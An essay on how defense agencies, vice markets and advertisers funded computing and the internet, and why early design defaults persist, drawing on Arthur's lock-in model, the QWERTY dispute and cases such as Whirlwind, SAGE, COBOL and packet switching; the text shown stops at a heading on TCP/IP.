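# Who Paid for Computing, the Internet and Online Payments, and Where Regulators Have Leverage over AI

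## General-purpose technologies, their payers and how design defaults last

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual meaning in a 1995 article. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of the US government's regular survey of science and engineering, gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples.

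Electricity is the textbook example of a general-purpose technology. Power stations at first sold current mainly for lighting. Factory owners later replaced the central steam engine and its shafts and belts with a separate electric motor on each machine, which let them lay out the building to suit the work. Computing followed a similar course, starting with machines that calculated ballistics tables and sorted census returns. As components became smaller and cheaper, computers spread to payroll offices, telephone exchanges, cars and cameras, and those industries developed products that the builders of the first computers had no reason to plan for.

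General-purpose technologies are hard to fund at the start. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg pointed out that much of the gain goes to the industries that use the technology, so the maker of a better motor or chip collects only part of its value and invests too little. Those industries can't count on better motors or chips arriving, so they invest too little as well. Someone with an urgent need can break this deadlock by paying early. A payer here is anyone whose money sustains a technology's development, whether they are a grant-giver, customer, advertiser or investor.

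Three kinds of payer recur in the histories of computing, the internet, home video and online payments. Defense agencies, above all in the United States, paid for early computers and for research on computer networks. Vice markets (legal or half-legal consumer demand for pornography, paid sexual chat or gambling) brought early customers to home video and to online card payments. Advertisers paid for much of the web. Their spending alone doesn't show how much they shaped these technologies, and people repeat some of the best-known stories about their influence, such as the common claim that pornography picked the winning videotape format, far more often than they check them.

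A payer may leave behind a default, which is a design or rule that applies unless someone makes an effort to change it. Some defaults disappear when the funding ends, but a lasting default stays in place after the payer whose needs shaped it is no longer important. Artificial intelligence also fits the definition of a general-purpose technology, and regulators who want to influence it need some idea which early choices are likely to last.

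### Four ways that money shapes a design

The most visible route is a written specification, which sets out what a machine must do before anyone has built it and leaves a record for historians. In the 1950s, for example, the US Air Force required the computers of SAGE, its air-defense network, to keep up with aircraft in flight. A specification binds only the contractor who signs it, but the contractor's engineers take the solution with them to their next job.

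A guaranteed first purchase can favor one design even if the buyer doesn't specify any. The buyer promises to take a set quantity at a price that covers the cost of early units, which tend to be expensive and unreliable. As the maker gains experience, its costs fall. The version that happened to suit that buyer then reaches ordinary customers before rival versions, with its worst faults already fixed.

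A research funder chooses the topic and the people rather than buying a product. It also attaches conditions to the grant, such as publishing the results, sharing the equipment with other laboratories and keeping commercial traffic off the equipment. These conditions affect who may use the work and build on it more than they affect a machine's features.

A payer can influence a product's design without asking for anything. A company that depends on one source of income will tend to keep the features that protect that income and drop the ones that threaten it, and the payer may never learn that there was a choice. Advertising income has a lot to do with why third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser on many websites, have lasted so long. This kind of influence is the hardest to document, because nobody had to write anything down, and it is also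 the easiest to invent a plausible story about afterwards.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Lock-in is the usual explanation for why a design stays in use after its payer has gone. So many people use the design that switching is no longer worthwhile, even to a better one. This happens where a design becomes more valuable as more people use it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, where a track width is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines share it.

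The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, published in 1989. Getting it published took six years. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the first version as a working paper, counts 14 rewrites. The paper has since been cited more than 13,000 times, according to a commentary by the social scientist Scott Page.

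That first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers only care about using the same side as everyone else. Sooner or later one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, and the remaining drivers adopt it.

The model itself has two designs, A and B, competing to replace something obsolete. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each takes one unit of whichever design is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, but for all of them a design is worth more if more people already have it. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, restate the condition under which a user who prefers B takes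 A anyway. With slightly simpler symbols it is:

a + s × (users of A) > b + s × (users of B)

Here a and b are what the two designs would be worth to this user if nobody else had either, and s is the benefit that each existing user adds. Moving the terms around gives a threshold:

A's lead in users > (b − a) ÷ s

The user chooses A over B once A's lead in existing users exceeds B's intrinsic advantage divided by the benefit each existing user adds. If B is intrinsically worth 10 more to this user and each existing user adds 0.5, the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. At a lead of exactly 20 the user is indifferent, and at 21 they choose A.

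If one early customer buys 30 units of A before anyone else buys, that head start is worth 30 × 0.5 = 15 to the next user. This exceeds B's advantage of 10, so the next user chooses A regardless of taste. A's lead grows to 31, which makes A slightly more attractive to the following user, and B never sells a unit. This happens even if the early customer never considered which design was better for other people.

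Without such a customer, the lead moves up and down at random. If the two groups' preferences mirror each other, each design has an even chance of winning, and standard results for random walks show that it takes an average of 441 purchases for one of them to lead by 21. A smaller early order of ten units of A wouldn't decide the outcome, but it would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%.

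Arthur concluded that the winning design may be the worse one, and that knowing everything about supply and demand isn't enough to predict which design will win. Small accidents at the start don't average out, as they would in an ordinary market, and once one design has won, small taxes or subsidies no longer change what people choose. He suspected that the petrol car was an example of this. Petrol seems to have gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the time and large makers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol.

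He thought a less dramatic sequence was the most common in practice, however, and it best describes the role of payers. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it, and better alternatives can't gain users. In the model, this is a run of users who all prefer A, followed by an endless line of users who all prefer B. With the numbers above, 21 users who prefer A are enough to lock it in. A defense agency that buys first and then leaves the market to civilians would correspond to those first users.

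The result doesn't hold everywhere. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites fill up, so it ends up sharing the market with other sources. Two designs can also coexist if the benefit of extra users levels off early enough. Arthur's critics attacked the assumptions he made to keep the model simple, which were that nobody owns either design, can set its price, or waits to see what others will do.

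### The dispute over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard is the case that made the theory famous. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent six years rearranging the keys. The metal bars that carried the letters struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see, and jammed when two rose in quick succession. Rearranging the keys reduced the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

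QWERTY's early lead was slight. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival machines without typebars that could jam soon appeared. Some of these used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 their makers began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's layout from the beginning. A keyboard is of little use without someone who has learned it, so employers bought the machine that most typists knew, and typists learned it because most employers had it. As more people adopted the layout, using it became cheaper for everyone. Retraining a typist was costly, while refitting a machine was getting cheaper, so the makers of other keyboards switched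 to Remington's layout instead of typists having to learn a new one.

David also called QWERTY the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak, an education professor, had patented in the 1930s. According to that research, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Their popular article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they searched several libraries for the Navy's report on its typing experiment before finding a copy with a Dvorak society. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18, who had further training on QWERTY, started at 29 and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak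 group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent and was serving as a Navy officer, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

In the 1950s, Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University ran a better-controlled test for the General Services Administration, the US government's property and purchasing agency. He retrained ten government typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then gave them more Dvorak practice while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill practiced on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that the retraining would never pay for itself.

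Strong's experiment was small, with ten typists in each group, but the ten-day figure still looks indefensible, and so does the strongest version of David's claim, which depends on it. The implications for lock-in itself are less clear. Strong found that switching isn't worthwhile for people who already type on QWERTY, which is roughly what lock-in means. Evidence against the theory would have to show that Dvorak is no better for beginners either. Liebowitz and Margolis can cite later ergonomic studies, which found differences of a few percentage points at most.

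Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory directly in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where they separate three claims that people tend to confuse when they say "history matters". An early choice can last and do no harm. It can last and turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or it can last even though people knew, or could have found out, that something better was available and worth the cost of changing. Only this last kind, which they call third-degree path dependence, is a failure that anyone could have corrected, and they think it is rare.

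Their reason is that somebody can usually profit from preventing it. In an example they take from Arthur, the first user gets 10 from design A and only 4 from design B, and every user picks A, although B would be worth more to everybody once many people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the designs as two sites for factories, each with a landowner who can charge more rent as the site fills up. If 100 firms are expected, the owner of the site that is better in the long run can afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting the first arrivals, and the rival owner only 1,450, so the owner of the better site can outbid the rival. A patent or copyright can give the owner of a design the same incentive as the landowner.

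This is a good argument where an owner sees the future gains and can collect them, but an open technical standard or a payment rule may have no such owner. The argument also covers only what customers will pay for. If a design harms people who neither buy nor sell it, no owner gains by subsidizing a less harmful one.

Laboratory evidence tends to support the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports experiments from 2009 in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how often people in a market stay with an inferior product. They found no cases and wrote that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. A laboratory session can't reproduce years of training on a keyboard, so the results probably apply more to simple coordination than to habits.

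Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test the supposed myths about QWERTY's origins and evolution, and strongly supported David. That work bears more on how the layout came about than on whether it disadvantages typists. David's 1985 article describes the keyboard as an illustration and leaves open how much of the world works the same way. He returned to the general case in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, which treats path dependence as part of a wider search for a historical social science. Galbraith and Kay (2025) continue the dispute in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blaming David's article for fixing two misconceptions in many readers' minds.

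Whether QWERTY prevailed on merit is hard to settle. Nearly every country with a Latin alphabet uses it or a close variant. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign of merit, since American habits should have carried little weight abroad. But those countries could just as well have copied the layout when they imported the machines and teaching manuals.

The dispute matters less for the study of payers than its intensity suggests, because a payer's needs can permanently shape even a good design. Showing that a default did harm therefore requires separate evidence from showing that it lasted.

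### Collingridge's dilemma

Lock-in gives governments a timing problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is built into so many other things that changing it is slow and expensive.

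Arthur's model gives rough numbers for the expensive half of the dilemma. Right after the 30-unit purchase in the earlier example, a subsidy of just over 5 on each unit of B would win back the users who originally preferred B. Once A leads by 1,000 users, the subsidy has to exceed 490. The other half of the dilemma resembles the second of Liebowitz and Margolis's three cases, a choice that turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Such a choice wasn't a mistake given what people knew, as they would point out, but a government that has to live with the result still needs to decide whether to pay for changing it.

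Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that escaping technological lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology, and that political decisions could provide it. In their simulations, however, lock-in persisted even when they changed the strength of the network benefit by orders of magnitude. When a change was large enough to break the lock-in, the market usually locked in to the other technology instead. The two technologies could coexist over the long term only in a large market.

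Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and keeping alternatives available while the effects are still unknown. That is easier if one can tell early which choices are likely to become hard to change. Historical cases can help with this only if they are sound.

### Three tests of a lasting default

It is easy to make up a story after the fact about how a payer shaped a design, because rich customers and successful designs often occur together. Three questions help to test such stories. The keyboard is a convenient first example to try them on, with Sholes's jamming typebars taking the place of a payer's need.

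*Does a document from when the design was chosen record the need?* A contract, a specification or a letter between engineers is much stronger evidence than an interview given thirty years later. The claim that Sholes rearranged the typewriter's keys to prevent jams is reasonable, since he did it while he and his backers were trying to fix a machine they couldn't yet sell. The popular story that he wanted to slow typists down is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

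One way to test whether a payer's need shaped a design is to check whether designers without that need chose differently. If people without the payer arrived at the same design, the payer's money probably wasn't the cause. Several makers whose typewriters had no typebars did start with another keyboard, which supports the story that Sholes arranged his letters to prevent jamming. But the Caligraph had typebars and a different layout, and in 1889 one of its typists managed 179 words in a single minute. So jamming gave Sholes a reason to move his letters, but it didn't require his particular arrangement. The comparison also has to use early, independent choices, because later adopters may have copied.

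*Did the design survive the payer's decline?* A design that suits the payer needs no special explanation while the payer is still paying, so the decline has to be dated. David puts the end of the mechanical case for QWERTY in the mid-1890s, just as the typewriter industry was settling on it. By 1985 Apple was selling a computer with a built-in switch from QWERTY to Dvorak, but David doubted that many owners would use it.

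## Defense money and the design of computers

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer in the United States, because people with desk calculators couldn't produce firing tables for new guns fast enough. It began running late in 1945, after the war had ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Little of its design lasted, as later builders gave up both its decimal digits and its method of programming, which required operators to set switches and plug in cables.

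*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, reports that government paid for roughly three-quarters of the whole field before 1960. Federal contracts covered more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still covered 35% in 1963, trailing off only in the late 1960s. Across the computer industry, the federal share of research and development fell to about 25% in the mid-1970s and 15% in 1979. However, most of what companies count as research and development is product development, and the National Research Council puts the government's share of research alone at about 40% in the early 1980s. Designs that survived past the 1960s therefore outlasted the dominance of defense buyers, though defense money was still funding research.

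### Whirlwind's budget and its rescue

Whirlwind, a much more influential computer, started as part of a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop a simulator that could imitate any aircraft, so that the Navy wouldn't need a new one for each model. A simulator has to respond to the pilot's controls as fast as a real plane would, which engineers call working in real time. Few other computer projects of the 1940s needed this, because scientists could wait for their answers. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, found analog machinery too slow and switched to a digital design early in 1946. His team soon set the cockpit aside and set out to build a fast general-purpose computer.

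Forrester had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By March 1946 his estimate for the computer alone was $1.9 million, and by 1947 it was almost $3 million. In 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics research budget. Redmond and Smith (1975), in *Project Whirlwind*, quote the head of that office's computer branch calling Forrester's estimates "fantastic". Another Navy scientist called a cheaper Raytheon computer the better investment, but within a year the Navy was advised to cancel the Raytheon contract because the company couldn't fulfill it. For the 1951 fiscal year Forrester asked for $1.15 million, but the Navy planned to give him $250,000 to $300,000.

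The project survived because the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Air Force set up a committee on air defense under George Valley, an MIT physicist, who wanted to combine the reports of many radars and needed a computer that could keep up with them. In March 1950 Valley offered about $500,000 of Air Force money. The Navy eventually spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. The total was about twenty times Forrester's first figure, though for a very different machine. On April 20, 1951, Whirlwind directed three successful interceptions, each time guiding the pilot from about 40 miles away to within 1,000 yards of the target.

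SAGE, the air-defense network that grew out of these trials, cost $8 billion to $12 billion in total. Its first direction center opened in 1958 and its last in 1963, by which time military planners feared missiles more than bombers.

### Magnetic core memory

Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which stored binary digits as spots of charge inside vacuum tubes. Each tube held 256 digits and cost about $1,500, and the laboratory expected to make one or two good ones a week. Some parts of a tube's surface worked for over an hour without error, while others failed within five minutes. A bank of sixteen tubes could hold 256 numbers or instructions. Jacobs (1986), in *The SAGE Air Defense System*, recalls that the first program for tracking an aircraft and directing an interceptor had to fit in this memory. The experimental network that followed needed about 20,000 instructions.

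Forrester's replacement was a grid of wires with a small magnetic ring, or core, at each crossing. A ring magnetized in one direction stood for 1 and in the other for 0. He needed a material that would stay as it was under a weak current and flip completely under a stronger one. The computer could then send half the necessary current along one wire and half along another, and only the ring where they crossed would flip. This way, 64 wires, 32 in each direction, could select any one of 1,024 rings. To read a ring, the computer set it to 0 and checked another wire for the pulse caused by a flip. A pulse meant the ring had held a 1, which the computer then wrote back.

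The first metal rings took about 10,000 microseconds to flip, but rings that arrived in October 1949 took about 30. By 1953 core memory, with an access time of 9 microseconds, had replaced all of Whirlwind's storage tubes.

The military need behind core memory was the Navy's, though the Air Force paid to finish the work. Redmond and Smith trace Forrester's demand for speed to the flight simulator. He began testing rings in June 1949, before the Soviet test and about seven months before Valley's committee first visited him, so the dates don't quite fit the familiar story that the need to track bombers produced the invention.

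Other designers' work weakens the case for military influence. The Computer History Museum lists three people who filed core memory patents before Forrester did in 1951: Frederick Viehe, a Los Angeles street inspector and amateur inventor, An Wang of Harvard, and Jan Rajchman of the electronics company RCA. Somebody would probably have built core memory without Whirlwind, though perhaps some years later and without a large buyer waiting. Core memory outlasted its first funder's dominance and remained the default until about 1973, but it didn't lock anyone in, because semiconductor memory then displaced it.

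### Telephone links and screens

SAGE needed radar reports from many sites in one place. Sending a whole radar picture took several megahertz of bandwidth and an expensive microwave link. Jack Harrington's group at an Air Force laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, noticed that only a few spots in each picture were aircraft. Their equipment sent only the distance and direction of those spots, as binary numbers, at 1,300 digits a second, which an ordinary telephone line could carry. IBM counts 25,000 telephone lines in the finished SAGE network. A modem put the numbers onto the line, and Jacobs describes an improved version of it as the foundation of a commercial Bell Telephone data service.

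The modem does well on all three tests. Harrington's group built it for radar and demonstrated it in 1949. AT&T, whose customers mostly wanted voice calls, kept its long-distance network analog through the 1950s. People still connected home computers by modem in the 1990s.

At the direction center, the computer converted the reports into map positions and drew them on screens. To label an aircraft, an operator held a light gun over its spot and pulled the trigger. When the screen next lit up at that point, a photocell in the gun sent a signal. The computer identified the aircraft by matching the signal to the spot it was drawing at that instant.

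A rival proposal from the University of Michigan shows that air defense didn't require this arrangement. Under that proposal, operators at the radar sites would have followed each aircraft by rolling a ball that moved a cursor, with help from an analog computer. Michigan had only a paper design, while MIT could show visitors a working system. Jacobs adds that MIT's president staked the institution's prestige by offering to withdraw. The light gun later fell out of use, and pointing at things on a screen became universal with devices closer to Michigan's ball.

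### How the technology reached IBM's customers

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million from them. Douglas Noble reports that Air Force contracts brought in over half of the company's electronic data-processing revenue during the 1950s. According to the online History of Computer Communications, IBM's engineers were struggling in the summer of 1954 to give their commercial 702 computer enough memory. They already had Forrester's core memory from SAGE, and the company announced two new models that used it that year.

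SAGE also contributed to SABRE, the airline reservation system that IBM marketed in 1964. Booking agents, like radar operators, need immediate answers from records that many people are changing at once. SABRE is stronger evidence of SAGE's lasting influence than the sale of any one component, because an airline had its own reasons to pay for the design.

IBM paid for the 701, which it called the Defense Calculator, with its own money rather than the government's because managers wanted to own any patents, according to the History of Computer Communications. They had some assurance, though, that the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy one. Livermore's specification for a later machine required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes.

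### Integrated circuits and silicon

An integrated circuit puts transistors and the connections between them on one piece of semiconductor. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each paying for a different way to shrink electronics at the time, and none had chosen Kilby's. The government became important as a customer. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile.

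| Year | Federal share | Federal purchases ($ million) | Other customers' purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

These figures from Slomovic include NASA and some civilian agencies, so the military share alone was lower. The federal numbers for the first three years are estimates. Federal purchases grew almost thirtyfold while their share fell by nearly two-thirds. Other customers bought $6 million worth in 1964 and $197 million worth in 1968. By then, the makers had learned how to cut their costs by filling the early military orders.

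Customers who were less concerned than the military about weight and reliability chose differently at first. IBM, then the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers and shipped none in a computer until 1969. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, who worked out how to manufacture the circuits in quantity, was selling to the military, so he wasn't a neutral judge of its spending. He thought the government's early money had drawn in much more from companies, and estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million had grown into about $100 million of research spending.

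Silicon is a better example of a lasting default than the integrated circuit. Early transistors used germanium, which was far cheaper to work with. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56, according to the History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. But germanium devices failed at temperatures that military equipment had to withstand, and the armed services were willing to pay for silicon. Germanium led in production until 1966. The federal government's share of semiconductor purchases then fell from 27% that year to 12% in 1977, but silicon remained the default. This resembles Arthur's case in which a run of early users share a preference and later users follow them. Silicon also forms a surface oxide layer that makes integrated circuits easier to produce, though few buyers cared about this in 1954. It is hard to argue that the military's preference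 left later users with a worse material.

### ARPA's grants for time-sharing and graphical interfaces

The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. ARPA's computing office opened in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had published a paper on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. He wanted people to work with a computer in a continuous exchange, instead of handing in a job and coming back for the result. His office focused more on choosing research groups than on choosing products. A program manager with a good idea had to convince only two people above him.

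Its largest early commitment was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970, mainly for time-sharing. A time-sharing computer gives each user a brief turn in rotation, so quickly that everyone seems to have the machine to themselves. Sharing made economic sense because a large computer's power rose roughly with the square of its price. Ten users who pooled the price of ten small machines could buy one as powerful as a hundred small machines, so each user's share was ten times the power of a small machine.

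Project MAC shows a weakness in the documentary test. Its official justification was military command and control, but Licklider, who handed out the money, later said in an interview that he wanted interactive computing. The paperwork records a need that mattered less than his preferences. Time-sharing also didn't depend on ARPA. MIT's first system ran in 1961, and the National Research Council credits its design to a grant from the civilian National Science Foundation. ARPA increased the scale of the work, which put pressure on manufacturers. When IBM wouldn't modify its machines for Project MAC, MIT went to General Electric, and by the mid-1970s almost every mainframe on sale offered time-sharing.

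Bell Laboratories was a partner in MIT's second system but pulled out in 1969. Two of its researchers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, then wrote a simpler operating system, Unix, whose descendants and imitators now run most servers and smartphones. Even a phone with a single owner has software that keeps user accounts separate, a default that dates from when people had to share expensive computers. Phone makers now also use it to keep apps from accessing each other's data.

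ARPA also supported work on graphical interfaces at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI. Douglas Engelbart's group there developed the mouse and in 1968 demonstrated on-screen editing and linked documents. Xerox and then Apple turned these ideas into products, but the National Research Council notes that graphical interfaces became commonplace on personal computers only in the 1990s, about thirty years after the SRI research. The mouse was not required for any weapon, so it is hard to compare this work with that of designers outside defense. Xerox developed the interface much further with its own money, which suggests that ARPA's support mattered most at the start.

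Weapons contracts mostly produced components, such as core memory and modems, while the grants produced ways of working and people who knew them. ARPA encouraged its researchers to publish, and it concentrated its money on a few universities that couldn't employ all the students they trained, so graduates took their methods elsewhere. ARPANET, its computer network, spread partly in this way. But a loosely run weapons project could spread knowledge much as a grant did. One of SAGE's designers recalled that his laboratory built a 65,000-word memory from "a pocket of money that was for advanced research" without asking anyone. The company that wrote SAGE's software had trained over 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers.

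Two later programs suggest what happens when a defense agency keeps tighter control. From 1979 the Pentagon spent close to $1 billion on very fast chips for weapons and limited publication and commercial use. Slomovic reports that Intel refused to take part and went on developing comparable chips by itself. Between 1983 and 1993 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, ran a billion-dollar Strategic Computing program that promised the armed services robotic vehicles and an electronic assistant for pilots. In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), the reviewer John Alic found few civilian spin-offs. The program's best-known product was a line of highly parallel computers, 90% of which went to federal agencies or defense contractors. Alic thought it was too early to judge the program, since ARPANET had also taken decades to reach the public.

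### Why COBOL spread and Ada didn't

The Pentagon twice tried to settle which programming language people would use. In 1959 it brought together computer makers, users and academics to define a common language for business programs, which became COBOL. A 1960 purchasing rule required manufacturers selling or leasing computers to the Defense Department to supply COBOL with them, unless they could show that the language would bring no benefit. COBOL became the standard language of business computing, and banks and government offices still depend on programs written in it.

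Ada came out of an effort that the Defense Department began in the mid-1970s, when it found that its contractors were using hundreds of programming languages and dialects. The department held a design competition, published the standard in 1980 and required Ada for major weapons software from 1983. Congress wrote a version of the requirement into law in the early 1990s, and the Pentagon dropped its mandate in 1997. Ada is still used in aircraft, railway signaling and other systems where a software fault can kill people, but few programmers elsewhere adopted it.

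The COBOL rule applied to computer manufacturers, while the Ada rule applied to contractors working on weapons. A manufacturer that had written a COBOL compiler, the program that translates the language for a particular machine, could offer it to every insurer and bank that bought the same model. A contractor could comply with the Ada rule without changing anything in its civilian business.

Timing also favored COBOL. In 1960 government was the dominant customer and there was no common business language. By 1983 the Pentagon was a small part of the software market, and far more programmers were trained in languages such as C and Fortran than in Ada. Early Ada compilers were also slow and expensive. In terms of Arthur's threshold, the COBOL rule gave its language an early lead, while the Ada rule came after other languages already had one. COBOL also suited civilian buyers, since payroll work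 in the Air Force was much like payroll work at a department store, whereas Ada's designers were thinking mainly of computers built into weapons.

The Defense Department's contribution to COBOL was to get competing manufacturers to support the same language. A language in COBOL's style would probably have appeared anyway, because IBM and Honeywell were developing business languages that also used English-like commands.

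### Numerical control of machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that Air Force money changed who controls the work in a machine shop. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, had proposed guiding a milling machine with calculated positions instead of a machinist's hand. The Air Force gave him a contract in 1949. He brought in MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, where Whirlwind had begun, and the lab demonstrated a working machine in 1952. A programmer wrote the cutting tool's path as numbers, and a punched tape carried them to the machine. Few companies wanted to buy one, so the Air Force paid for about a hundred and placed them with its aircraft contractors.

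Record-playback was an alternative to numerical control. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the recording then controlled the rest of the run. General Electric had a version working in the late 1940s. Noble thought it lost for two connected reasons: the Air Force wanted very complex parts and cared little about cost, and managers wanted to move decisions from unionized machinists to an office. Numerical control suited both, but it was too expensive for small shops.

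One reply is that record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could cut by hand, and the curved surfaces of new jet aircraft were often too difficult for that. Engineers could also correct a numerical program without making another part. On this view, the Air Force chose the better method for its own work. But the method may not have suited shops making simpler things, which was much of Noble's complaint. The Air Force's influence is also hard to separate from that of managers, since employers with no military contracts had the same reasons to want control over the work.

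Noble's account does well on the first two tests. The contracts record what the Air Force needed, and record-playback shows that engineers without its requirements had tried something else. Builders in Japan and Europe later adopted numerical control too, but they could study MIT's results, so their choices weren't independent. The evidence on survival is mixed. Numerical control is now the normal way to run a machine tool, but from the 1970s microprocessors made the controls much cheaper. Japanese manufacturers sold compact machines to small workshops, and many of the machines had a keypad on which the machinist could write or change the program.

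## Public research money and the design of the internet

ARPANET, the computer network that ARPA started building in 1969, was the first part of what became the internet. Public agencies paid for most of the design work over the next 25 years. ARPA funded the early networks. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports civilian research, connected the universities, and the Web came from a European physics laboratory. Large companies such as IBM also ran networks in those years, but mostly with proprietary technology that competed with the internet's.

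### Two reasons for packet switching

A telephone call in the 1960s kept a line open from end to end until someone hung up. Computers exchange data in short bursts, so a line held open for them would be idle most of the time. Packet switching cuts a message into small blocks called packets, each carrying the address of its destination. A small computer at each junction stores an arriving packet, checks it for errors and passes it along whichever line looks best at that moment. The receiving end puts the packets back in order. Packet switching lets many users share a line and lets packets go around a broken one.

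Paul Baran worked out this method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up by the US Air Force, so that military commanders could communicate after a nuclear attack. Baran (2002) recalled in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* that RAND's simulations had shown that an attack on American nuclear forces would also knock out long-distance telephone service. Most telephone equipment would survive, but calls depended on too few switching centers.

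In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted the stations that survived and could still reach the largest surviving group. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect the stations, almost every station that survived a very heavy attack could still reach the others. Adding more links than that helped little. Even links that were down half the time made little difference as long as the stations worked.

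In such a network, a signal might have to pass through many stations by an unpredictable route. AT&T's telephone system could connect only five switched links in a row before the call quality became unacceptable. Baran therefore made every signal digital, so that each station could pass on a clean copy, and put the address in every block. In a simulation where half the network was destroyed at once, the other half was routing traffic effectively again within a second.

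Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, was paying for expensive computers at many sites and wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the machines at another. Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that built the network, wrote in *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) that ARPA had estimated that duplicated effort more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software. The program's main goals were to learn how to connect computers and to make computer research more productive.

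ARPA's contractors first planned to have their computers dial each other over ordinary telephone lines. Wes Clark of Washington University suggested putting a small computer between each site's machine and the telephone line, so that the sites wouldn't have to handle errors and routing themselves. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, read Baran's reports in 1967 and recruited him as an adviser. The finished design split messages of up to 8,000 bits into packets of about 1,000 bits. Baran later wrote that he was "not responsible for the ARPANET" and called his role very minor.

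The British computer scientist Donald Davies came up with packet switching independently of Baran in 1965 and chose the same packet length, 1,024 bits. He wanted people at distant terminals to get quick responses from a computer, so packet switching would probably have appeared without the threat of nuclear war. Baran's military purpose better explains how many spare links he wanted. He thought 1.5 times the minimum number of links would be more than enough for a network that nobody was going to attack.

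Larry Press reviewed the early papers and found that most gave resource sharing as ARPANET's goal. He wrote in *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability* (Press, 2009) that robustness under attack became a goal only later, with TCP/IP. Another participant in that discussion, however, remembered people in the early 1970s saying that the technology could survive "hostile battlefield conditions", and suggested that ARPANET's leaders may have given different audiences different reasons for the project.

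### How TCP/IP became the standard

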